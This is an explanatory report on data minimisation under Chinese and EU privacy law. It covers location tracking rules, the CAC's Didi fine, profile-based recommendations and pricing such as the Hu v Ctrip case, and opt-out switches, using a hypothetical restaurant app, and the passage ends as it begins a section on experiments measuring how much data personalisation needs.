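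A few recorded locations are often enough to single someone out, because few people share the same combination of places. Suppose a city has 20 million phone users and one in a thousand is near a particular office at noon. That leaves 20,000 people. If one in a thousand of those sleeps in a particular neighbourhood, 20 remain, and a third place would probably leave only one. In practice, the number falls more slowly, since colleagues often live in the same areas.

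De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues measured this effect in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), using 15 months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people. The records showed only the hour and the nearest antenna, yet four randomly chosen points singled out 95% of the people. Uniqueness fell roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser would reduce it by only about a fifth.

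A colleague who knows four places where someone has been could find that person's unique track in the file, even with no name attached, and then read the rest of it. Replacing account numbers with codes therefore does not anonymise location records.

### Where Chinese rules draw the line

A location track is sensitive information under Article 28 of the PIPL, while a city-level location normally is not. According to Morgan Lewis, GB/T 45574-2025, the national standard on sensitive information, distinguishes rough location from three kinds of sensitive data: continuous and precise positioning tracks, vehicle tracks, and continuous records of a person's activities.

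The texts conflict on whether a single precise location reading is sensitive. The 2020 version of GB/T 35273 includes precise position among its examples of sensitive information, and the CAC also called it sensitive in 2022, when it penalised the ride-hailing company Didi. The 2025 standard lists only movement tracks, so under it one reading outside an office at lunchtime is ordinary information. However, under the statutory test, information is still sensitive if its leak or misuse could easily cause harm, and a single reading can meet that test. For example, leaking the current position of someone hiding from a violent former partner could endanger her life.

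The standard also leaves unclear when repeated location readings become a track, because it sets no minimum number of readings or maximum interval between them. An operator could argue that readings taken at lunch and dinner are not "continuous", since they do not show how the customer got from one place to the other. That argument is reasonable for two or three readings, but a month of such readings would probably show where she lives and works, and would almost certainly single her out.

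The standard's test for combined data supports treating a stored history as sensitive. Conventus Law reports that the June 2026 draft revision of GB/T 35273 would add a similar rule to its definition of sensitive information. The better view is therefore that the restaurant app may treat one nearby search as ordinary, but should treat a month of stored searches with coordinates as sensitive.

Morgan Lewis reports that the standard makes an exception for the location and tracking data that jobs such as food delivery generate, provided companies use the data only to perform the service. The restaurant app could therefore show a courier's progress on a map without treating the track as sensitive, but it would lose the exception if it also used the track to study his habits outside work.

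This exception is hard to reconcile with Article 28, because a leaked track can harm a courier as much as anyone else. A recommended standard also can't remove an item from a statutory list, so operators should be careful about relying on the exception. The drafters listed in *GB/T 45574-2025* (2025) include the courier company SF Express, Alibaba (which has a food delivery business) and Beijing Xiaoju Technology, an operating company of Didi.

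When an app collects sensitive data continuously, the standard also calls for persistent or regular reminders. A navigation app could use a floating window, voice prompt, vibration or status bar icon. These reminders help because people may agree to share their location at the start of a journey and then forget that the app is still recording it.

### The Didi decision

On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion). It also fined the chairman and chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Liu Qing, one million yuan each. The formal announcement is two paragraphs long, but an unnamed CAC official gave more detail in answers to journalists. DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (2022) reproduces and translates both texts.

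The official described 16 violations under eight headings. The figures count items of information, not people:

| The CAC's finding | Items |
|---|---|
| Illegally collecting screenshots from users' photo albums | 11.96 million |
| Collecting too much clipboard and installed-app information | 8.323 billion |
| Collecting too much information about passengers | Faces: 107 million; age groups: 53.5 million; occupations: 16.3 million; family relationships: 1.38 million; "home" and "work" addresses: 153 million |
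| Collecting too many precise positions | 167 million |
| Collecting too much information about drivers' education, and storing their national ID numbers in plain text | Education: 142,900; ID numbers: 57.8 million |
| Analysing passengers without clearly telling them | Travel intentions: 53.976 billion; city of residence: 1.538 billion; business or leisure trips to other cities: 304 million |
| Frequently asking ride-sharing passengers for an irrelevant telephone permission | Not given |
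| Failing to explain purposes accurately and clearly | 19 purposes |

A ride-hailing app needs location data, and the 2021 list of necessary information includes a passenger's location and track. But the CAC objected to Didi collecting precise latitude and longitude while passengers were reviewing its designated-driver service (which sends someone to drive a customer's own car home), while the app was running in the background, and while a phone was connected to Orange Vision, a Didi device that records street scenes. Someone writing a review has finished her journey, so the app no longer needs her location. The decision shows that data necessary for one function can be excessive a few minutes later in the same app.

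The CAC's finding on home and work addresses doesn't depend on phone positions. Saved addresses let a passenger book a familiar journey quickly, but Didi could drive her between two addresses without knowing that one was her home and the other her office. With the labels, an operator knows immediately what it would otherwise have to infer from many recorded positions. The CAC did not explain why it considered this collection excessive, so it is unclear whether an app may still offer the labels as an option.

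The finding on travel intentions is the most relevant to personalisation and by far the largest. The items in the table add up to the CAC's total of 64.709 billion, of which travel intentions make up 83% and precise positions about 0.25%. A company that holds relatively few positions can therefore make a great many inferences about where people want to go.

The CAC objected that Didi had analysed passengers' travel intentions without clearly notifying them. It did not describe the analysis itself as excessive. The decision is therefore strong evidence that a service must disclose predictions about people's movements, but it doesn't settle how many predictions a service may make once it has disclosed them and has a legal ground. The finding that Didi inferred passengers' cities of residence without proper notice also shows that coarse information can cause legal problems.

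The CAC relied on the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the PIPL and the Administrative Punishments Law, among other rules. It did not link individual findings to specific articles. By its account, the violations began in June 2015 and lasted seven years, but the PIPL had been in force for less than nine months when the CAC announced the fine. The published texts do not show how many of the items date from those months.

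The CAC also withheld its national security findings, saying the law prevented it from publishing them. It accused Didi of evading supervision and only pretending to comply, and called the penalty "special". DigiChina's *Unpacking the DiDi Decision* (2022) notes that the review followed a New York share listing that regulators had reportedly warned Didi about. Brussee writes in *Didi fine marks new phase in Beijing’s rectification of tech sector* that national security appears to have been the real motive.

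The size of Didi's fine is a poor guide to the penalty for excessive location tracking, so the CAC's list of findings is more useful to other companies. Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022) calculates that the fine exceeded 4% of Didi's annual revenue, close to the PIPL's 5% maximum. But the CAC did not publish its calculation, as Pekingnology's *Cyberspace regulator's Q&A on DiDi's $1.2b fine* points out, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fine relates to location.

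### The location clauses in the 2026 draft

The CAC's draft app rules of January 2026, which are not yet binding, would turn some of the objections in the Didi case into general limits. Conventus Law describes three different rules for location:

- **Live positioning.** Functions such as map navigation and takeaway delivery could read a position repeatedly, but only as often as necessary.
- **Searches, location labels and content recommendations.** The app could read the position once when the user opens or refreshes the page.
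- **Background tracking.** Apps generally could not track users in the background.

The second rule would let an app use someone's location to choose what to show her without tracking her movements. If she opens a video app in Chengdu, it could take one location reading and recommend local videos. If she keeps watching as her train leaves the city, the app could not take another reading until she refreshed the page. Automatic reloads should not count as refreshes, because the app could then keep tracking her.

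Jiang describes finer permission choices by time, frequency or precision. For location, these might let a user allow access only while using an app, limit it to one reading an hour, or share her district but not her street.

Some phone systems already offer part of this. According to Android's *后台位置信息访问权限提醒*, a guide to background location reminders, users of Android 10 can let an app access their location only while they are using it. A change notice for OpenHarmony, an open-source operating system from China, describes separate permissions for approximate, precise and background location. An app must request approximate location before it can request precise location, and users can grant background access only by changing the settings.

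How often an app reads location is harder for users to control. Android's *后台位置限制* explains that, since version 8, Android has limited all apps in the background to a few location updates an hour, to save battery power. The draft would give users a choice, but most people have little idea how many readings an app needs, so a default limit would probably protect more of them.

According to Lusheng Law Firm, the draft would also require complex services with more than 50 million registered users, or over 10 million active users a month, to seek public comments at least seven working days before changing their collection rules. If the restaurant app grew that large and decided to read positions more often, users could object before it did so.

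### How many readings the restaurant app needs

Suppose a customer opens the app for lunch and dinner and refreshes the list once. The app's functions would need very different numbers of readings:

| Function | Readings of her position per day | Less intrusive method |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0 | She types in the address |
| Nearby search | 3 | The phone sends a rounded position |
| Taste profile | 0, or 96 with a background reading every 15 minutes | The app uses her orders and the district of each restaurant |

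Delivery involves tracking the courier, not the customer. If the courier's phone reports its position every 10 seconds, it produces 120 readings during a 20-minute trip. Reporting every 30 seconds produces 40, which is still enough to show the customer roughly when the meal will arrive. The operator should choose the lower rate unless it can show that it needs the higher one, for instance to give the courier turn-by-turn directions.

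The background option for taste profiling would produce 2,880 readings in a 30-day month, 32 times as many as the nearby search. The readings might show that the customer goes to a gym or often walks past a bakery, but her orders, which the operator already holds, are better evidence of her taste in food. The draft would generally bar the background readings. Even without the draft, the operator would struggle to defend them under Article 6 of the PIPL, because it has a less intrusive way to learn what she likes. Android's *在后台访问位置信息* similarly advises developers that most uses need location only while someone is interacting with the app.

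A nearby search can also work with less precise data. A coordinate with five decimal places specifies a position to within about a metre. In Shanghai, rounding both coordinates to two decimal places moves the position by up to about 730 metres. That would be too inaccurate to show which restaurants are within a few minutes' walk if the server used it alone, but the phone can correct the error:

1. The phone rounds its position before sending it.
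2. The server returns all restaurants within 3.75 km of the rounded point.
3. The phone removes those more than 3 km from its true position and sorts the rest by distance.

The extra 750 metres ensures that the server includes every restaurant within 3 km. If restaurants are evenly spread, a list of 300 grows to about 470, which is little extra data for a phone to handle. The customer sees the same restaurants, sorted by exact distance, and the operator never learns which building she is in.

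Rounding does much less to protect a stored history. The customer would still supply 90 rounded positions a month, and the 2013 experiment suggests that even coarse positions single people out when there are enough of them. The draft's rule of one reading per page has the same weakness, because it limits collection but not how long the operator stores positions. The operator should also delete each position after the search. If it needs to know where demand is highest, it can keep a count for each district with no account numbers.

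### Cars that record where they go

Cars produce more continuous location data than most apps, and China has had separate rules for them since 1 October 2021. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Automotive Data Security (for Trial Implementation)* (2021) summarises four principles that the rules encourage companies to follow:

- process data inside the vehicle unless it is necessary to send it out
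- collect nothing by default on each drive, unless the driver changes the setting
- match the range and resolution of cameras and radars to what the function needs
- anonymise or de-identify data as far as possible

Under the first principle, a car could store a list of restaurants and suggest a nearby one without sending its position to the manufacturer, much as the restaurant app calculates distance on the phone. The default on collection is stricter than normal phone permissions, which usually last until someone withdraws them. The third principle covers cameras and radars and does not mention position, but the same reasoning would apply, since a weather display needs only the city while turn-by-turn navigation needs the road.

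These principles are weaker than the PIPL's duties because the rules only "advocate" them. The PIPL's requirements still apply to personal information in the car.

Vehicle positions can also raise national security concerns, which may help explain the CAC's secrecy about Didi. Beijing Municipal Government's *数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* (2025), a list of restricted data exports for the city's free trade zone, classifies precise vehicle coordinates and tracks in important sensitive areas as "important data". These areas include military zones and government premises. A company must pass a security assessment before it sends such data abroad, even if the driver consents, because the restriction protects the state as well as the driver.

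### Location in EU law

The GDPR lists location data in Article 4 among the identifiers that can make someone identifiable, but treats it as ordinary personal data unless it reveals something in a special category. Most people eventually go somewhere that suggests their health, religion or politics, so a long and precise record of movements is difficult to treat as ordinary data in practice. China's law reaches a similar result more directly by classifying a record of movements as sensitive, whichever places it includes.

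Separately from the GDPR, Article 9 of the EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive limits how telecoms companies may use location data that they do not need to carry calls or messages. They must either anonymise the data or obtain consent to use it for an additional service. With consent, they may use it only for as long as the service needs it, and users must be able to pause the processing free of charge. The rule covers the phone network, so it normally does not apply to an app operator that gets coordinates from the phone.

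Article 5(3) of the directive matters more for apps. It requires consent to store information on a user's device or read information from it, unless this is strictly necessary for an online service that the user has explicitly requested. The restaurant app can rely on that exception to read a customer's position when she taps "nearby", but it needs her consent to read her position in the background to learn her tastes.

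An EU operator might have a legitimate interest in personalising its ranking, but it still needs consent to read the phone's position for that purpose. This reduces the difference between EU and Chinese law. The operator has more freedom with delivery addresses already on its server, because it can use those without accessing the phone again.

Neither EU law specifies how often an app may read a position, so regulators decide this under the general rule on data minimisation. In March 2023 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined the scooter rental company Cityscoot €125,000. Cityscoot had recorded its scooters' positions every 30 seconds during rentals and kept the journey histories. It argued that it needed the data to handle traffic offences, complaints, customer support and theft. The CNIL found that none of these purposes justified nearly continuous tracking and that the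 company could have offered the same service without it.

The Chinese draft would require a similar judgement for live navigation and delivery, because it limits location readings only to "the minimum necessary frequency". For recommendations, it would allow one location reading each time the user opens or refreshes the page. An inspector could check this limit by monitoring when the app requests a position, without having to decide whether a reading every 30 seconds was reasonable.

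## Recommendations, advertising and prices based on profiles

Whichever legal ground a handler relies on, Article 24 of the PIPL regulates how it uses profiles to decide what to show people, what to offer them and how much to charge them. Most of the article concerns how handlers use information rather than how much they collect. It matters for data minimisation mainly because it lets people refuse personalisation, and a handler that may not personalise for someone has less reason to collect data about them.

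### The duties in Article 24

In Creemers and Webster's translation, Article 24 sets these duties:

| Duty | When it applies | Example in the restaurant app |
|---|---|---|
| Make the decision-making transparent and the results fair | All automated decisions that use personal information | Tell users that past orders affect the ranking |
| Avoid unreasonable differences in prices and other trading conditions | All automated decisions that use personal information | Don't charge loyal customers more for delivery |
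| Offer an option that does not target personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse | Pushing information or marketing by automated decision | Let users sort restaurants by distance instead |
| Explain the decision, and let the person refuse to have a program alone decide | Decisions with a major influence on a person's rights and interests | Explain why a customer can't pay next month |

The PIPL does not specify how much a handler must disclose to be transparent. The CAC and three other departments added some detail in provisions on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 16 requires a service to clearly tell users about its algorithmic recommendations and publish their basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms (DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022). The restaurant app could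 explain that it ranks places by distance, delivery time, past orders and what restaurants pay for promotion. Article 16 does not mention source code or the weight of each factor.

The duty to produce fair results can conflict with data minimisation. Wang (2024) notes in *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China* that incomplete data can disadvantage people it underrepresents, such as borrowers who do little online. A lender might therefore argue that it needs more information to treat them fairly. But Wang warns that irrelevant data makes false predictions more likely. A lender would usually do better to seek the specific information it lacks, such as a record of rent payments, than to collect more data of every kind.

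Article 55 of the PIPL requires an impact assessment before a handler uses personal information for automated decisions, even if none of the information is sensitive. The assessment must cover whether the purpose and method are necessary, and the handler must keep the report for at least three years. An inspector can therefore ask the company behind the restaurant app for its written reasons for using a year of orders.

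### The off switch and profile tags

The 2022 provisions cover ranking and search filtering as well as personalised feeds, so they apply to the restaurant app's list. Article 17 requires a service to give users either an option that doesn't target their individual characteristics or a convenient way to switch off algorithmic recommendations. If a user switches them off, the service must immediately stop providing them. It must also let users choose or delete the profile tags it uses for personalised recommendations.

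The State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations also require online platforms to offer an off switch for personalised recommendations that is easy to understand, find and use. Platforms must also let users refuse pushed information and delete tags about their personal characteristics. These regulations outrank the 2022 provisions, so they give the switch and tag deletion a firmer legal basis.

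*Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) points out that a general recommendation algorithm still operates after a user opts out of personalisation. The restaurant app could continue to rank places by popularity and delivery time. It could probably also sort them by distance, since using a customer's location at the moment of a search doesn't require judging her tastes.

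Deleting a tag achieves little if the app can recreate it. If a customer deletes "likes Sichuan food" but the app keeps her orders and runs the same program again, the tag will return. For the deletion to last, the operator must either record that she does not want the tag or stop making that kind of inference about her. A profile stored as a row of numbers is harder to control because it has no readable labels for her to delete. The closest equivalent would be to reset the whole row.

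Article 10 of the 2022 provisions bars services from using keywords for unlawful or harmful information as tags. According to DigiChina's summary of changes, an earlier draft also barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the departments removed that phrase from the final version. Article 10 therefore doesn't ban a tag like "big spender", although an operator that used one to raise prices would probably violate other rules.

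A recommended national standard, GB/T 45392-2025, covers the security of automated decisions that use personal information. It took effect on 1 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *6 cybersecurity national standards covering operational security and automated decision-making*. MLex's *China sets security standards for automated decision-making using personal data* (2025) lists general requirements, separate requirements for algorithms, feature generation and decision-making, and special requirements for settings such as education. Feature generation is the step that turns behaviour into tags or numbers. Regulating it separately makes sense, because an app can infer far more about a customer than it needs, even when the resulting decision is harmless, such as which noodle shop to list first.

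### Does the switch also stop collection?

The restaurant app's switch could work at different points in its personalisation process:

- The app ignores the customer's profile when it ranks restaurants, but keeps updating the profile.
- It also stops making inferences about her, but still logs what she taps and scrolls past.
- It also stops logging her behaviour for personalisation.

She would see the same list each time, but only the last version reduces collection.

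Article 24 of the PIPL lets people refuse targeting, and Article 17 of the 2022 provisions requires the service to stop providing recommendations. Neither article mentions collection, so neither clearly requires the last version.

Other articles of the PIPL fill most of this gap. If the operator relied on consent to personalise, a customer who turns the feature off is in effect withdrawing that consent, so Article 47 requires the operator to delete the data it held on that basis. Article 6 limits new collection to what a purpose needs, and the operator can no longer cite personalisation as a purpose for this customer. It may still collect data for other purposes:

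| Information | After the customer turns off personalisation |
|---|---|
| Delivery address | The app still collects it for each order |
| Past orders | The operator may keep them for refunds and disputes, but not use them for ranking |
| Taps and scrolling | The app stops logging them, unless it needs particular records for another lawful purpose |
| Profile tags | The operator deletes them and doesn't recreate them |
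| Advertising identifier | The app stops collecting it for targeted advertising |
| Position | The app reads it when she taps "nearby", but not to learn her habits |

The regulators took a similar view when they announced their 2026 enforcement campaign on 2 April. The part on internet advertising targets the platforms that connect advertisers with apps and websites, as well as the media that display the advertisements. Its list of problems, in the translation by Sabio (2026), in *Announcement by the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission*, includes:

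- collecting more information than necessary
- failing to disclose that information will be used for advertising and profiling, or who receives it
- failing to provide a clear and accessible way to turn off personalised recommendations
- continuing to collect personal information after people turn them off
- failing to let people delete tags about their personal characteristics.

According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), the requirement to stop collecting information goes beyond what many global platforms currently do. The regulators probably meant only information that a company collects to personalise, but the announcement does not limit the requirement to particular kinds of information. Read literally, it would prevent the restaurant app from collecting the address of anyone who had turned off personalised advertising.

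The announcement creates no new duty, but it suggests that regulators consider a switch inadequate if it only changes what users see. The same reasoning should apply to recommendations outside advertising, because it follows from the PIPL's rules on consent and necessity.

By August 2026, regulators had ordered fixes to products from more than 1,000 companies and institutions over advertising, profiling and personalised advertisements, according to MLex's *China tightens app-data governance, targets ad profiling in nationwide campaign* (2026). This total covers several kinds of problem, so it doesn't show how many companies kept collecting data after users switched personalisation off.

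An operator could still try to keep its logs by claiming another purpose for them, such as "security" or "service improvement". It should have to explain which records it needs for that purpose. Records of failed logins may help detect stolen accounts, but a list of every dessert shop a customer scrolled past probably won't.

### Do the switches work?

There is little public evidence on whether the switches in Chinese apps stop data collection. *算法推荐终于可关闭，中国规定开世界先河*, an article published in translation by the American think tank CSIS, describes finding and trying the switches in 2022 on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and Taobao, a shopping app. Such a trial can show whether a feed changes, but not what the company's servers still record.

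Researchers have tested opt-outs more systematically under European and Californian law. *Opted Out, Yet Tracked* (2022) simulated users with different interests and compared advertisers' bids to reach them with bids for a control user. If advertisers still bid more for the users with known interests after an opt-out, they were probably still using the data. The study also checked whether advertisers shared data through their servers and matched cookies in the browser, and found that data use and sharing often continued after opt-outs. *Exercising the CCPA Opt-out Right on Android: Legally Mandated but Practically Challenging* (2024) examined whether Android's advertising setting and a separate privacy signal limit data collection by apps.

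These results are a reason to be sceptical of opt-outs, but they don't show how Chinese apps behave. The bidding method would also be harder to use on a large app that sells its own advertising, because outsiders can't see the bids. Researchers could instead test the restaurant app like this:

1. Create two accounts, and order only Sichuan food from one and only noodles from the other.
2. Turn off personalisation on both, and compare their lists at the same time and place. Similar lists would suggest that the app no longer uses the profiles.
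3. Browse dessert shops from one account for a month without ordering.
4. Turn personalisation back on. If dessert shops immediately rise on that account's list but not on the other's, the app probably kept logging what the user viewed.

The test could expose a defective switch but not prove that one works, because the app might keep the logs without using them for ranking. Only an inspector with access to the operator's systems could check whether the logs are kept.

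### Prices that depend on a profile

Chinese consumers use the term 大数据杀熟 for apps' practice of charging loyal customers more. Chen's *Big Data Swindling* defines it as raising online prices for existing customers who buy the same goods and services as others. The practice can be profitable because someone who always uses one app may be less likely to compare prices elsewhere.

Article 24 bans only "unreasonable" differences, and the PIPL doesn't define the word. The restaurant app might charge more to deliver to a distant address because the delivery costs more, or it might charge a customer an extra yuan because a program predicts from her profile that she will pay it. Article 21 of the 2022 provisions is aimed at the second case and bans unreasonable differences based on consumers' tendencies, trading habits and similar characteristics.

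Newer rules are more specific. The Rules on Pricing Conduct of Internet Platforms apply for five years from 10 April 2026, according to Allen & Gledhill's *China's new internet platform pricing rules* (2026). Jiemian News' *China tightens oversight of online platform rules, curbs price discrimination* reports that they ban basing prices on a consumer's willingness or ability to pay without the consumer's knowledge. *Beijing releases new rules to regulate internet platform pricing behaviour* describes a ban on covertly charging different prices for the same product under identical conditions.

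Both descriptions focus on secrecy, but a platform that personalises prices openly can still breach the PIPL, because Article 24 makes no exception for unreasonable differences that a handler has disclosed. EU consumer law relies more on disclosure. It requires online traders to tell buyers when they have used automated decisions to personalise a price, but does not generally ban the practice.

China's market regulator and the CAC also issued measures on platforms' own rules, *网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (2025), which took effect on 1 February 2026. The measures require platforms to make and apply their service agreements, trading rules and personal information rules openly and fairly. According to Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026), platforms may not use profiling to offer different users different prices.

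Guo Ru, a product manager at a large internet company interviewed by Sixth Tone, expects platforms to use less visible ways of charging customers different prices. Screenshots make it easy to prove that two people saw different prices, but a platform could show everyone the same price and give existing customers smaller coupons. If the restaurant app charges everyone 5 yuan for delivery but gives new customers a 3-yuan coupon and existing customers a 1-yuan coupon, new customers pay 2 yuan and existing customers pay 4 yuan. Article 24 covers "trading conditions" as well as prices, so it can apply to coupons. But many shops offer discounts to attract new customers, and the Chinese outlet Tide News has called for clearer criteria to distinguish lawful promotions from unlawful discrimination.

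According to Guo, platforms mostly recommend products that match what they think a user will pay, rather than changing prices. The restaurant app could show a big spender expensive restaurants first while charging everyone the same for each dish. The ban on unreasonable prices would be difficult to apply in that case, so the option to turn off personalised recommendations would protect the user better.

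HKU Business School's *The Dark Side of Algorithms* warns that laws promoting fair prices could backfire if companies' pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high together without an explicit agreement. This risk is a reason for competition authorities to monitor pricing algorithms, but it does not justify letting companies profile customers secretly.

The pricing rules also support data minimisation. To estimate how much a customer will pay, an app might collect her phone model and the number of times she compares prices. If the law forbids that use, the operator can't claim the data is necessary for it. The operator may still need the phone model to display the app correctly, but not for a pricing profile.

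### Hu v Ctrip

The best-known Chinese case on this subject concerned a hotel booking. 孙敏's *《财经法规与职业道德》课程思政优秀案例设计书*, a university teaching case, gives the facts. On 18 July 2020 a woman surnamed Hu booked a room at the Hilton in Zhoushan for 2,889 yuan through Ctrip, the Chinese travel app of Trip.com Group. She was a "diamond" member, which Ctrip advertised as giving hotel discounts of 15% or more.

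When Hu checked out the next day, the hotel's invoice was for 1,377.63 yuan. Ctrip explained that the hotel's original price was 1,621 yuan and that its supplier had received a discount for paying early. Ctrip offered to refund the 1,268 yuan she had paid above the original price. Hu sued, arguing that Ctrip had used her personal information to profile her and quote her a high price.

The Keqiao District People's Court in Shaoxing ruled for her in July 2021. It ordered Ctrip to refund the rest of the difference and pay three times the full difference as punitive damages for fraud:

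| Item | Yuan |
|---|---|
| Difference between what Hu paid and the hotel's invoice | 1,511.37 |
| Refund that Ctrip had already offered | 1,268.00 |
| Rest of the difference | 243.37 |
| Three times the full difference | 4,534.11 |
| Total, including the refund already offered | 6,045.48 |

This explains why news reports give different amounts. Sixth Tone's figure of nearly 4,800 yuan matches the total without the refund Ctrip had offered, while Caixin's *Trip.com Loses Lawsuit Over Undisclosed Third-Party Bookings* (2022) gives the full 6,045.48 yuan. Caixin reports that the Shaoxing Intermediate People's Court upheld the lower court's decision in January 2022.

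The reasoning in 孙敏's account doesn't show that the court recognised price discrimination through big data, although Sixth Tone notes that people often cite the case as the first in which a Chinese court did so. The court found that Ctrip had not clearly separated its own offers from those of other sellers, had not identified the seller, and had not warned Hu about the risks of booking rooms through agents. Agents could reserve rooms at no cost and resell them at twice the price, and Ctrip had failed to supervise them. Because Ctrip advertised itself as cheap and reliable, Hu could reasonably believe that its price was no higher than the hotel's.

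Anyone who booked the same listing could have paid the same marked-up price. To show that her profile had raised the price, Hu would have needed evidence that Ctrip offered the same room to someone else for less under the same conditions. The case therefore shows that a platform can commit fraud by hiding who sets a price and how much they mark it up, but not that Ctrip's algorithm charged her more because she was a loyal customer. The first judgment also came before the PIPL took effect.

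Hu had also asked for a change to the app. *Trip.com ordered to make exception to privacy policy in lawsuit* reports that the first court told the company either to let her use its services without accepting its privacy policy and service agreement, or to stop collecting unnecessary information. 孙敏 also reports a ruling, presumably on appeal, that refused the option to use the app without accepting these terms. The court reasoned that Ctrip couldn't provide its services without details such as a name and phone number, and that requiring it to serve people who provided no information would be too harsh. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to requiring the app to collect only what a booking needs.

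A case about the delivery platform Meituan shows how hard it is to prove price discrimination. In July 2018, Liu Quan paid a 4.1-yuan delivery fee for a sandwich meal. Thirteen minutes later, another user ordered the same meal from the same shop to the same building and paid 3.1 yuan for delivery. Liu sued over the difference and lost in two courts. According to 孙敏, the judges found that demand had changed between the orders and fees had adjusted with it, so the user was not the only difference.

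Liu could have avoided that problem by having two people place the orders at the same moment, but the prices of a single pair of orders might still differ by chance. The platform can do a much better test by running its pricing program twice and changing only the customer's profile. Regulators would need either this test or the records to repeat it, because comparing screenshots taken at different times proves little.

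### Decisions with a major effect

Article 24 gives people stronger rights when an automated decision has a major influence on their rights and interests. They can ask the handler to explain the decision and refuse to have it made by a program alone. The PIPL doesn't list which decisions qualify. Refusing someone a loan normally should, but ranking one restaurant above another should not. For the restaurant app, the most serious decisions might concern its couriers, whose pay depends on which jobs a program gives them. Article 20 of the 2022 provisions separately requires platforms to protect workers' pay and rest when they use algorithms to allocate work.

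Article 22 of the GDPR is the closest equivalent. It covers decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats it as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to object first. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human involvement, give their view and contest the decision.

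The PIPL's right to refuse has no such list of exceptions, so it is broader in that respect. But it only helps people who know about the decision and use the right, whereas the GDPR's prohibition applies automatically.

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the Court considered what counts as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, used a program to predict how likely people were to repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA disclosed only the general method and treated the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only prepared information and that the lender made the decision.

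On 7 December 2023 the Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. Otherwise, a gap in the law could leave people unprotected, because the lender might not know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency could deny making a decision.

The same question could arise in China, because the PIPL's definition of automated decision-making requires a decision as well as an assessment. If the restaurant app bought credit scores for its "pay next month" option, the scoring company could say that it only assessed customers. Chinese courts don't have to follow *SCHUFA*, but its reasoning would fit Article 24 well, since companies could otherwise avoid the duty to explain by having one company score customers and another make the decision.

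In February 2025, the Court also clarified what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), where a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a form the person can understand, and that providing a complicated formula is not enough. Article 24 of the PIPL sets no comparable standard.

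### Objecting to profiling in the EU

Article 21 of the GDPR gives people two rights to object to profiling. One lets them object to direct marketing at any time without giving a reason, and the company must then stop processing their data for that purpose. Because the GDPR defines processing to include collection, the company must also stop collecting their data for marketing. EU law therefore reached the same position as China's 2026 announcement through its general definition of processing.

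For other profiling that relies on legitimate interests, people who object must give grounds relating to their particular situation, and the company may continue if it has compelling reasons that outweigh their interests. An EU customer who dislikes personalised restaurant rankings may therefore have to explain why, whereas a customer in China can turn them off without giving a reason.

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act is closer to the Chinese switch. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer at least one option for each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. But it covers only services that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A restaurant app with two million users would be exempt in the EU but not in China, where Article 24 of the PIPL has no size threshold. Like the Chinese rules, Article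 38 doesn't require the option without profiling to be the default, and it doesn't directly address data collection.

### Opt-out or opt-in?

The PIPL formally requires both an opt-in and an opt-out for most commercial personalisation. The handler normally needs people's consent before it starts profiling them, and Article 24 lets them refuse later.

In practice, this can work much like a pure opt-out, because a user may accept the privacy policy when she first opens an app and find personalisation already on. According to the article in which a user tried the switches on Zhihu and Taobao, many common apps have them on the settings page, where a user has to look for them.

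The default matters because many people never change it. If only 5% of the restaurant app's one million users ever change this setting, an opt-out would leave 950,000 people with profiles and an opt-in only 50,000, even if users' preferences were the same in both cases. An opt-in also prevents collection before people choose. Under an opt-out, people who refuse have to rely on the operator to stop collecting their data and delete what it already has.

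Supporters of opt-outs can reasonably reply that many people like useful recommendations but won't look for the setting that turns them on. If only a few enthusiasts opted in, the model would learn from an unrepresentative group and might work badly for everyone else. An opt-in would also add to the consent requests that users already approve without reading.

These arguments are fairly strong for ranking restaurants by a customer's past orders in the same app. Customers can see the benefit and probably expect the app to remember what they bought. A visible switch could protect them well enough if it also stopped the logging. The arguments are much weaker for advertising based on tracking people across apps, because users have less reason to expect it and more of the benefit goes to companies. That kind of profiling should be off until a user turns it on.

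Under the PIPL, a restaurant app should ask customers before it uses their data to rank restaurants or target advertising. It could wait until a customer has placed a few orders, then ask whether it may use them to rank restaurants, with "yes" and "no" buttons of the same size. Until she answers, the app would have no reason to log what she scrolls past. It could ask about advertising separately.

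## How much data personalisation needs: the experiments

Under Article 6 of the PIPL, whether the restaurant app may use three years of orders instead of three months depends partly on how much the older orders improve its ranking. Researchers can measure this by removing data from a recommender system and checking how much worse its suggestions become. In experiments with films and songs, systems often worked almost as well with far less data. But when Alibaba removed all personal data from its home page recommendations, sales from those recommendations fell by about four fifths.

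### Defining enough data

Tying the amount of data to a measure of performance, as Biega and colleagues propose, is called performance-based minimisation. If H is a person's full history, S is a part of it and Q measures recommendation quality, the operator looks for the smallest S that satisfies:

Q(S) / Q(H) ≥ η

The threshold η (eta) is the share of quality that the operator must preserve. If η is 0.95, the operator may discard data until quality falls to 95% of the full-data level.

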